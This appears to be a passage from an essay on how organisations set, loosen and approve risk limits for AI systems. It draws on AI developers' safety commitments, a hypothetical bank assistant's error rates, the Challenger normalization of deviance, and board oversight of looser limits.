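Anthropic changed what it would tolerate because of what its competitors were doing. Its argument may be correct, but it isn't evidence that the models had become safer, and any developer with a competitor can make the same argument. A promise to pause is most useful when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, which is also when this argument is most tempting. In Anthropic's favor, it announced the change and gave reasons that critics could dispute, whereas xAI dropped its two numeric limits without an explanation.

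### Small breaches and vivid cases

A limit can also loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. Suppose the bank's fabrication rate is 5% above the last approved figure every quarter, and each time a manager approves it as close enough. After two years, the working limit has risen from 0.5% to 0.74%, and the bank should expect about 30 serious harms a year instead of 20.

The rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets weren't supposed to erode at all. Engineers found erosion after several flights, but when the shuttles kept coming home safely, NASA gradually came to treat some erosion as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the shuttle that broke apart in 1986. The 24 safe flights before the accident ruled out only failure rates above about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman,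 a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

The bank can guard against this by always comparing the rate with the original limit and by counting the exceptions it has granted. Five small exceptions in a year should go to the board even if none would have gone there alone.

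The opposite mistake is to rewrite the limits after one shocking case. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. A bank could make a similar mistake. Suppose its assistant gives wrong answers in 0.2% of 200,000 conversations about loans, and one of them ruins a customer. If the bank then sends all loan questions to staff who are wrong 0.5% of the time, wrong answers rise from 400 to 1,000, but they are spread across many employees and get no press coverage.

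A short pause is reasonable if nobody yet knows the cause. The bank can switch off loan answers for a week while it reads the logs. Once it has a new estimate, it can decide whether to revise the limit.

### Who should approve a looser limit?

Tightening a limit or pausing a system should be easy. If an engineer on duty stops the assistant by mistake, customers wait on the phone for a few hours. A looser limit exposes people to harm for as long as it is in force, so loosening a limit should require approval from at least the body that set it, with written advice from someone who doesn't profit from the product.

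The Financial Stability Board expects a bank's board to discuss any material change to the bank's overall risk appetite with its supervisor. AI developers mostly lack such a supervisor. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Executives who want to release a model can therefore overrule the group, and the check on them depends largely on how willing the committee is to object.

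The bank's board shouldn't consider a looser limit while the assistant is in breach of the current one, because the directors would be under pressure to approve whatever rate the assistant already has. If they do loosen the limit later, they should record which assumption changed, whether about the harm, the benefit or the cost of lowering the rate, and set a date on which the old limit returns unless they vote to keep the new one.
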